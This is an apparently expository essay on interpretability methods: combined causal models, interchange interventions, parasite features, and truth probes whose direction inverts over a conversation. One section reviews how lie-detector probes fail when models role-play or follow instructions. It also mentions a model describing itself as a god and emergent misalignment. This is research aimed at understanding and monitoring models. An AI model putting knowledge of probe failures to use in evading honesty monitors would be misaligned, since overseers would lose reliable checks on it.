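Researchers who study a trained network write equations for a high-level causal model and test it with interchange interventions. The model is often right about some of these interventions and wrong about others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore use several high-level models. They assign each input to one model, and each model has to be correct only about its own inputs.

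### Adding three numbers

Their main example is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, which they trained until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 without mistakes, a total of 1,000 sums. The network might add X and Y first, or Y and Z, or all three at once, and its answers would be the same in each case. Each candidate causal model therefore represents a hypothesis about one intermediate variable, P.

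| Candidates | Intermediate variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One number | P = X, P = Y or P = Z | P plus the other two numbers |
| Partial sum | P = X + Y, P = Y + Z or P = X + Z | P plus the remaining number |
| Complete sum | P = X + Y + Z | P |

The last candidate is trivial, because it requires only that the network hold its answer somewhere.

To locate P, they used *distributed alignment search*. A network may spread a concept over many neurons, so this method looks for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. It rotates the space so that swapping activations along the chosen directions has the predicted effect as often as possible. In the main analysis, they allowed P 256 of the several thousand directions.

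Up to layer 4, the search finds X, Y and Z separately, so the network has not added anything yet. By layer 11, only the complete sum is left. In between, every candidate except the trivial one is partly right. X + Y does better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has no access to Z when it reaches Y.

### The combined model

A *combined model* contains the intermediate variables of all its component models, but each variable has a value only on the inputs assigned to its model. On all other inputs it has the null value ∅. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a partition based on the size of X:

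$$P_{XY} = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad P_{YZ} = \begin{cases} y+z & \text{if } 3 < x \le 6 \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad P_{XYZ} = \begin{cases} x+y+z & \text{if } x > 6 \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The output adds any input that is not yet in the sum. For example, the inputs (2, 5, 4), (5, 2, 4) and (8, 1, 2) all add up to 11. For the first, P_XY is 7 and the output is 7 + 4. For the second, P_YZ is 6 and the output is 5 + 6. For the third, P_XYZ is already 11.

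The null value serves the same purpose as leaving "the pump is on" undefined in mode 2. The combined model also has context-specific independences, since the arrow from P_XY to the output is vacuous whenever X is greater than 3. But the pump's local maps kept the person's concept and changed its referent from motor A to motor B. In the combined model, the concept X + Y has a single location, and other concepts are used where it is undefined. A researcher could remap a concept as in the pump example by entering the same candidate twice with different locations.

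### How the program builds the partition

In the experiments, a program finds the partition. For each candidate, it draws an *evaluation graph* in which every input is a point. It runs the swap in both directions for each pair of inputs. The line between the two gets a weight of 1 if both swaps give the predicted output, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. With 1,000 inputs, each graph has 499,500 pairs. The program then assigns the inputs greedily:

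1. For each candidate, sort the unassigned inputs so that those with the most connections come first.
2. Go through the list and add an input to the candidate's group if the average weight within the group stays at or above a threshold λ.
3. Give the largest group to its candidate and remove those inputs from all the graphs.
4. Repeat until no candidate can reach the threshold on the inputs that are left. These go to the trivial model.

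Pîslar and colleagues work through an example with eight inputs, two candidate models and a threshold of 0.4. A greedy method assigns five inputs, with an average weight of 0.45, to the first candidate. No lines connect the other three inputs in the second candidate's graph, so the method assigns them to the trivial model. The method may miss better partitions, but checking every possible group would take too long.

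They give each combined model two scores. *Faithfulness* is its interchange intervention accuracy, and *strength* is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial model, which is the combined model's coverage. If Δ_trivial is the set of inputs that do go to the trivial model and N is the number of all inputs, then

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{N}$$

The partition by the size of X has a strength of 0.6, because X is greater than 6 in 400 of the 1,000 sums. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and a strength of 0. Assigning every input to a single other candidate gives a strength of 1 but usually reduces faithfulness. The threshold λ sets the balance between strength and faithfulness.

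### The results

Pîslar and colleagues analysed layer 7 for the sums, using thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At 0.9 and above, combinations such as Z with Y + Z covered more inputs than either candidate alone, and the combination of all the candidates covered the most. At 0.8, combining candidates made no difference.

The second task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". There may or may not be a "not" before X, before Y and before the whole expression. The connective is "and" or "or", and X and Y are each true or false, which makes 2⁶ = 64 inputs. The network could work from the inside out. It could also start with De Morgan's laws, which turn this expression into "X or not Y". The candidates are the inputs and intermediate steps of these two methods, including:

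- N, which records whether there is a "not" before X
- X′, the value of X after applying that "not"
- V, the value of X after applying both that "not" and the one before the whole expression

At layer 10, no single candidate covered more than about half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. Combining N with X′ raised this to 75%, and combining N with V raised it to 88%, or 56 of the 64 expressions. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every candidate covered all the inputs on its own.

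### What an unused location would score

The Boolean results are less impressive than they look. These expressions have only two possible values, so many swaps shouldn't change the output, and a location that the network doesn't use passes all of those tests. The paper doesn't report what such a location would score across all the tests, but we can calculate it.

The variable N has the same value in all 32 expressions with no "not" before X, so swapping N among them should change nothing. An unused location therefore passes every test on these inputs. V is true in 16 of the other 32 expressions, so swapping V among those 16 should also change nothing, and an unused location passes there too. Two unused locations can therefore cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%, with perfect faithfulness. No other choice of one group for N and one for V does better.

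The scores of 50% and 75% are thus no higher than unused locations could reach. The 88% is higher, so at least one of the locations in that combination must have had some of the predicted effects. The results at a threshold of 0.8 aren't surprising either, since an unused location passes about three quarters of all swaps of N or V. The locations probably were used, because the search looks for ones that have the right effects, but we can't confirm this from most of these scores.

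The sums are a harder test because, for the candidate X, an unused location passes only on the 10% of inputs with the same X.

A local map has to reach every high-level state, which would rule out such groups. Among expressions with no "not" before X, for example, no state of the location stands for "there is a 'not'".

### New inputs and swaps between groups

Pîslar and colleagues report each partition's scores on the inputs that the program used to build that partition. They hold out no inputs to test whether the groups also work for new ones. The task has only 64 expressions, so few could be held out. They trained each location for this task on 4,096 pairs, which is the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form, counting each input paired with itself.

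In the illustration with the sums, the size of X shows which model applies. The paper gives no such rule for the 56 Boolean expressions, so we'd have to look up each one in the program's list. The groups in the 2021 experiments on sentence pairs had the same problem.

The scores also leave out swaps between groups. Suppose the network runs on a sum from the X + Y group, and we insert the value of P_XY from a sum in the Y + Z group. In the combined model this value is ∅, and adding ∅ to Z has no result. But the network has no null value, so swapping its activations at that location still has some effect, which the combined model doesn't predict. If the 56 expressions are split evenly into two groups, only 1,512 of the 3,080 possible swaps between different inputs, or 49%, are within a group. The pump's local maps also don't predict what happens when someone changes the mode.

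### Any network and any algorithm

A model is easier to confirm if it only has to be right about some inputs, and some critics think models were already too easy to confirm. Philosophers had a similar worry about computation long before. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the transitions. Geiger and colleagues recount that a series of *triviality arguments* convinced many people that this wasn't strict enough. David Chalmers replied by also requiring the parts of the system to have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise.

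Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that even causal abstraction is trivial if we can use any map we like. Their theorem, which Geiger and colleagues also discuss, guarantees a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
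2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value any variable of any algorithm would have on that input. After a swap, the map has to translate the result back into activations, and the third assumption ensures that some activations lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third sometimes fail.

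They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy in a small trained network fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the separate comparisons are no longer available there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy. However, for one algorithm that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. They think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

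The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. The prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct continuation is "Juana". Only the larger models tested ever learn this. But with a non-linear map, an algorithm for the task fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. Those models have random weights and have learned nothing about the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

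They measured this accuracy on sentences they hadn't used to train the map, so an ordinary held-out test didn't expose the problem. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. A held-out test is therefore much more informative if its inputs differ from the training inputs in ways that shouldn't matter.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the largest model's accuracy as that model learned the task. This seems like a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that preference formally, and networks may encode some concepts non-linearly. Researchers who use only linear maps will miss those concepts, but if they allow all maps, they can find whatever they are looking for.

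Since Pîslar and colleagues use linear maps, the theorem doesn't apply to their results. They also learn each location from all the inputs before dividing the inputs into groups, so the map can't be fitted to a particular group.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. In their example, a language model correctly chooses singular or plural verbs, a task for which the subject's gender is irrelevant. Suppose one direction in its activations records gender, with value g = −1 for "the man" and g = 1 for "the woman". Another direction, with value n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for both.

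Two new coordinates, u = g and w = n − g, can describe the same activations. This change of coordinates is an invertible linear map, so it loses no information. For "the man", u = −1 and w = 0. If we swap in u = 1 from "the woman" and leave w unchanged, translating back gives n = w + u = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap therefore supports the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. The network never uses gender to choose the verb, but the map links the gender direction, which separates the inputs, to the unrelated number direction, which changes the output.

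They prove that a linear map of this kind exists under three conditions:

- Some direction clearly separates the two classes of input.
- Moving far enough along some other direction determines the output.
- The inputs within each class are close enough together, compared with their distance from the point where the output changes, that swaps within a class don't change it.

A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for pure rotations, the type of map that distributed alignment search normally uses.

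The experiments used a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on just two dimensions. This was enough to make gender control the verb in a Pythia model on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a network might compute a variable for "carry the one". If we swap in the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the slightly more flexible map reliably produced such changes. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a real feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned.

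Removing both dimensions from the activations lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Removing random pairs of dimensions had even less effect, so the two may contribute a little. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model makes little use of them.

### Finding a context by luck

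Choosing a context adds another freedom, even if the map is fixed. Suppose a candidate has nothing to do with the network, and each swap gives the predicted output with probability ½, like a coin toss. A group of k inputs involves k(k − 1) swaps, so among n inputs the expected number of groups of size k that pass every test is

$$\binom{n}{k} \cdot 2^{-k(k-1)}$$

A group of 4 involves 12 swaps and passes them all with probability 1/4,096. But 64 inputs contain 635,376 groups of 4, so we expect about 155 of them to pass. For groups of 6, the expected number is about 0.07.

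The table's second-to-last column gives these figures. The values in the last column rest on the assumption that each swap succeeds with probability ¾, as swaps of N and V do at an unused location.

| Group size | Swaps | Groups among 64 inputs | Expected to pass, if each swap succeeds half the time | Expected to pass, if each swap succeeds ¾ of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 635,376 | 155 | about 20,000 |
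| 6 | 30 | 74,974,368 | 0.07 | about 13,000 |
| 8 | 56 | 4,426,165,368 | less than 0.000001 | about 450 |
| 10 | 90 | 151,473,214,816 | less than 0.000001 | about 0.9 |

Testing more hypotheses also makes perfect groups more likely to appear by chance. The Boolean task has 12 non-trivial candidates and the network has 12 layers, which makes 144 graphs. At a success rate of ½, the expected number of perfect groups of 6 rises from 0.07 in one graph to about 10 across all 144. If a researcher instead names 6 inputs and one hypothesis in advance, the probability that all 30 swaps succeed by chance is about one in a billion.

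These calculations assume that the swaps within a group succeed or fail independently of each other. (Different groups can overlap, because expected numbers can be added even when groups share inputs.) In a real network, the outcomes are far from independent. At a success rate of ¾, we would expect less than one perfect group of 10 if the outcomes were independent, yet an unused location passes every test for N on a group of 32. Chance can therefore explain small groups but not large ones, which need a systematic explanation that may have nothing to do with the concept.

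### Contexts with a rule

One reply to these objections is to require a rule that assigns new inputs to a context before anyone runs a swap on them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this step in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They form groups in which at least 98% of the pairs pass in both directions, then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Some classifiers use human-readable features, and others use the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

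They begin with a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to evaluate (r ∧ s) ∨ t, where ∨ means "or". They first test a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a certain location holds the final answer, and 78% of the swaps succeed. In one of the two groups that the program finds, r ∧ s is false, so the answer always equals t. This suggests that the location holds t and not the answer. We can check this by calculating how often swaps should succeed. If the location holds exactly t, a swap fails only when t is false in the source and r ∧ s differs between the two inputs. With r, s and t each true half the time, this happens in 3/16 of cases, so 81% of swaps should succeed, close to the 78% observed.

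In the other group, r ∧ s is true, and the arrow from t to the answer is vacuous. Swaps within this group also succeed, but only because the answer is always true there. Li and colleagues use the boundary between the groups to improve the hypothesis. They add r ∧ s as a separate variable, find a location for it and repeat the procedure until they recover the whole formula.

Their second test produces a context closer to one that a person could use. The language model Gemma 2 2B reads ten statements, such as that John fills a cup with beer, and is then asked who filled a cup. The hypothesis is that it looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs of prompts pass in both directions. But the first group consists mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one. When Li and colleagues applied this rule to new prompts, 90% of the swaps succeeded,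 and 81% of the pairs passed in both directions. The classifier based on the sparse autoencoder reached 98% and 97%, but its rule is harder to read.

The positions in this group vary, so most swaps should change the answer, and a location the network doesn't use would fail the test. If all ten positions are equally common, the readable rule covers 40% of the prompts. The new prompts came from the same distribution as the old ones, so we don't know whether the rule would hold for a different topic or a longer list.

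The third test tried to locate where Llama 3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3% of the swaps succeeded overall. The program found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of about 98%, and a classifier assigned new cities to the right group 90% of the time. These contexts are easy to describe and hold up on new inputs. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the output, so a location that had nothing to do with language would score just as well. Results should therefore include the share of swaps within the context that should have changed the output, alongside coverage and accuracy.

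## Evidence that language models represent a concept differently in different contexts

Another way to test a concept is to locate it in one context and then check whether the same location still represents it in others. For the pump, this would mean finding in mode 0 that P is motor A, then reading motor A in modes 1 and 2. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the concept of a true answer, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google.

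### A direction for "factuality"

They began with general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question they added a version with the opposite answer, because otherwise a program could score well just by detecting the word "yes". They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded its activations while it processed the answer.

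They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds a direction in activation space that separates right answers from wrong ones. Each answer a to a question q gets a score φ(q, a), which is high if its activations look like those of a right answer. The *margin* summarises the scores for a set of questions:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here a⁺ is the right answer to a question and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A conversation that lowers all scores equally leaves the margin unchanged. Because the margin is a sum, it can be negative even if the right answer still scores higher on some questions.

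In the first test, the user told the model that it was opposite day, and two wrong answers followed as examples (one was that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica). The margin for new general questions became negative, and the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 99% to 11.8%.

This direction may just track which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule that out, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction to general questions both with and without the opposite-day instruction, so it had to separate true from false answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones. They used the new direction in the experiments on longer conversations.

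### What a conversation changes

In one conversation, taken from earlier research, a language model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers inserted both conversations as if Gemma had written them.

The margin stayed positive for general questions throughout both conversations, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, so wrong answers to those questions now looked more like right ones. The paper shows the margins only in graphs, but it lists how often the model's own answers were right.

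| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not listed |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not listed | not listed | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because people can reasonably disagree about the right answers to some of the consciousness questions. The stability of the general questions is also a little less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to analyse partly by how well it separated answers to general questions after these conversations. But the pattern was similar in all the later layers.

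The direction fails only for questions about chakras that come after the chakras conversation. It still works for general questions after that conversation, and for chakras questions without it. A context in which the direction fails therefore has to specify both the conversation and the topic.

Lampinen and colleagues also varied the conversation:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar.
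- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations.
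- When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras, the margin for chakras questions partly recovered. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, although the model still got 94.8% of them right.

The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed weaker changes of the same kind, and the 4B version showed little change. In Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, the simpler direction also flipped on opposite day. But Qwen3 got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right before any conversation, so the researchers had no baseline for the longer tests.

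### Three explanations

**The concept has moved.** The network may still distinguish true from false answers about chakras, but along a different direction, just as P moves from motor A to motor B. This can't fully explain a clearly negative margin. If the two motors run independently, motor A carries no information about P in mode 1, so we'd expect a margin near zero. The negative margin means that the old direction now carries something negatively correlated with the truth on these questions.

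**The model may have changed its opinion.** The direction would then work as before, and the model would now treat the claims about chakras as true. But an opinion shouldn't reverse every time the other side of an argument speaks.

The direction may always have tracked what the model's current role would assert, rather than factuality. The two usually match because the default role is an honest assistant. This fits the scripted argument, and it would explain why conversations that Gemma didn't write have as strong an effect as its own. It would also explain why stories have a weak effect, since writing about a civilisation inside the sun doesn't commit the writer to claiming that it exists. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation.

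The opposite-day control is evidence against the simplest version of this third explanation, because the stricter direction does not just follow what the model is supposed to say. But the direction could still track what someone in the model's current role would believe, since a person playing opposite day says false things without pretending to believe them.

### Other tests of truth probes

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many truth probes track something other than truth. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and tested eight earlier probes. In the strictest version, true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play the character. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probability that an earlier probe scored a random true answer above a random false one ranged from 0.33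 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance.

One cause was that the probes did not distinguish truth from instruction-following. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compares the correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square brackets. Nearly every earlier probe usually scored the wrong sum higher.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on questions where the instructions demand the false answer, much like the opposite-day control. The probe scored 0.976 on Llama with the characters and at least 0.900 on all three models, including Gemma 3 27B. So some direction still separates true answers from false ones when Gemma plays one of these characters. This is evidence against the idea that the model changes its opinion, at least for roles that a short instruction sets up.

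Both groups used the same model and trained against false instructions, but only one of the directions inverted. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues reads the activations at the end of the model's turn instead of at the word "yes" or "no". The tests also differed. The characters answered a single question, whereas the chakras conversation contains several earlier statements by the model. Von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work, so we don't know whether their probe would still work in one.

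Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and tested them on false claims those figures would have believed, such as that an "ether" transmits light. They used a probe to measure whether the model represented each claim as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested whether the model stood by a claim when challenged and whether it relied on the claim to answer a further question. Prompts and light fine-tuning produced convincing characters but hardly changed the probe scores. More thorough character training had a larger effect, as did *emergent misalignment*, where training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

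| Training | Shift of the probe towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses false claims about topics such as historical atrocities. The first row is evidence that not every truth probe follows the current role. After emergent misalignment, the best direction for separating true from false statements had also rotated by about 55 degrees. Here the representation of a concept changed between two networks with different weights, not between two contexts in one network.

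*Not One Belief* (2026) fits better with Lampinen and colleagues' findings. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe was fitted at the first turn and then frozen, and its output changed with the answer the model kept after the user replied. Either a change of opinion or a direction that tracks the current role could explain this result.

Inversion can also occur without a conversation or a role. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements worked almost perfectly on them from layer 4 on. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the probes sorted statements containing "not" almost exactly the wrong way round. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. One possible explanation is that the early layers only represent whether the parts of a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. Whether the parts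 belong together would match the truth of ordinary statements but be the opposite of the truth for negated ones.

A good test is whether one direction can separate true from false answers to both general and chakras questions late in the conversation, and then do the same in a conversation not used to fit it. If it can, the network still represents truth in a uniform way, and the first study picked the wrong direction. Fitting a new direction to the late chakras questions alone would be a weaker test. It would almost certainly succeed, because the old direction, reversed, still separates right from wrong answers to those questions.

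### A direction is not yet a causal map

A local map has to predict the effects of interventions, and none of these margins do. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer was in place, so changing them couldn't change that answer.

The researchers also fitted a direction in the model's activations just before the answer that predicts whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". They then *steered* the model by pushing its activations along this direction. With no earlier conversation, steering made "yes" more likely for questions about both chakras and consciousness. After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely for questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely for questions about consciousness.

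This resembles starting motor A in different modes, where the same low-level action has different high-level effects. But as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the direction with the negative margin affects anything, because the steering used a different direction at a different point in the text.

A causal map also needs a high-level model. In the pump example, F = P and L = P specify what should happen if the pump is on. If a language model treats a claim as true, we could expect it to defend the claim and reason from it, which are the two behaviours that Sturgeon and colleagues test. In their data, the model defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This correlation is real but weak, and interchange interventions could show whether it is causal by swapping the probed activations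 between a claim that the model defends and one that it abandons.

### One neuron on four datasets

The apparent meaning of a neuron can depend on the dataset used to interpret it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question dataset were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

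Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random groups of sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

However, this doesn't show that the neuron's role changes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the same neuron can pick out different topics in each. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did. The neuron is thus more like a mechanism that stays the same while each dataset covers a different range of its inputs.

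Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether the frequency of a word rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases. This was true of 23–30% of word–neuron pairs within any one dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four. Some directions therefore have a consistent meaning across datasets, but someone with a single dataset can't tell which ones.

Later, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argued that neurons that predict one particular next word are more likely to be consistent, but acknowledged that some could still be misleading. Lampinen and colleagues extend the problem of inconsistency to a single conversation. Different data is less likely to explain their case, because the question and answer are identical before and after the conversation.

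### When "short" doesn't start with S

Sparse autoencoder features can also fail on particular words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on most words that start with S, but on "short", a feature for that specific word is active instead.

The second feature also supplies the "starts with S" information in place of the first. Its component in the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as the first feature's, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes about as much. Removing the second feature had by far the largest effect on how strongly the model favoured the letter S. When Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of the feature before removing it, the removal made no significant difference.

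Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*. Training penalises an autoencoder for activating many features at once. To represent "short", it could activate one feature for the word and another for the first letter, but the penalty is smaller if the word's feature also represents the first letter. They reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general one stayed off whenever the more specific one was present.

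The autoencoder uses one feature to represent "starts with S" for most words and a different feature for "short". But an ordinary linear probe detects that "short" starts with S along the same direction as for other words. The switch between features therefore comes from the autoencoder, and the network itself needn't represent the concept differently for "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or the penalty didn't remove it. Absorption also matters for the 2026 method by Li and colleagues that uses autoencoder features to assign inputs to contexts, because a rule like "the S feature is active" would silently leave out the word "short".

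### Arithmetic with many small rules

Arithmetic provides better evidence that the network itself does different things for different inputs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active in subtractions when the result is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others respond when the first number is even or lies within a certain range.

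Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. They switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by 29% on average from a starting level of 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero because several rules support each answer. When the researchers switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from other rules.

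These experiments are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than the sentences that most activate a BERT neuron. They show that the neuron for results from 150 to 180 matters in some contexts and contributes little in others. But people defined the types of rule, so the network's own categories may be different. The models also read each number up to some limit as a single token, and models that read digit by digit may calculate differently.

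This fits the 2026 finding by Sutter and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B hardly depends on the location that seemed to hold "carry the one". The finding is some evidence that the model doesn't add the way children learn to at school, but it doesn't show that the model uses the rules Nikankin and colleagues describe.

Combined causal models fit arithmetic poorly because they assign each input to only one model, and the rules overlap. For example, "226 − 68" falls under both a rule for even first numbers and a rule for results between 150 and 180. As with the room with ten lamps, a labelled graph would describe such rules more compactly than a multinet.

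But the *answer* may still have a single location. From layer 16 on, one linear probe could decode all the possible results with high accuracy from the activations at the last position in the prompt. If interchange interventions confirmed this, "the answer is 158" would need only one map, even though different neurons help produce answers in different ranges.
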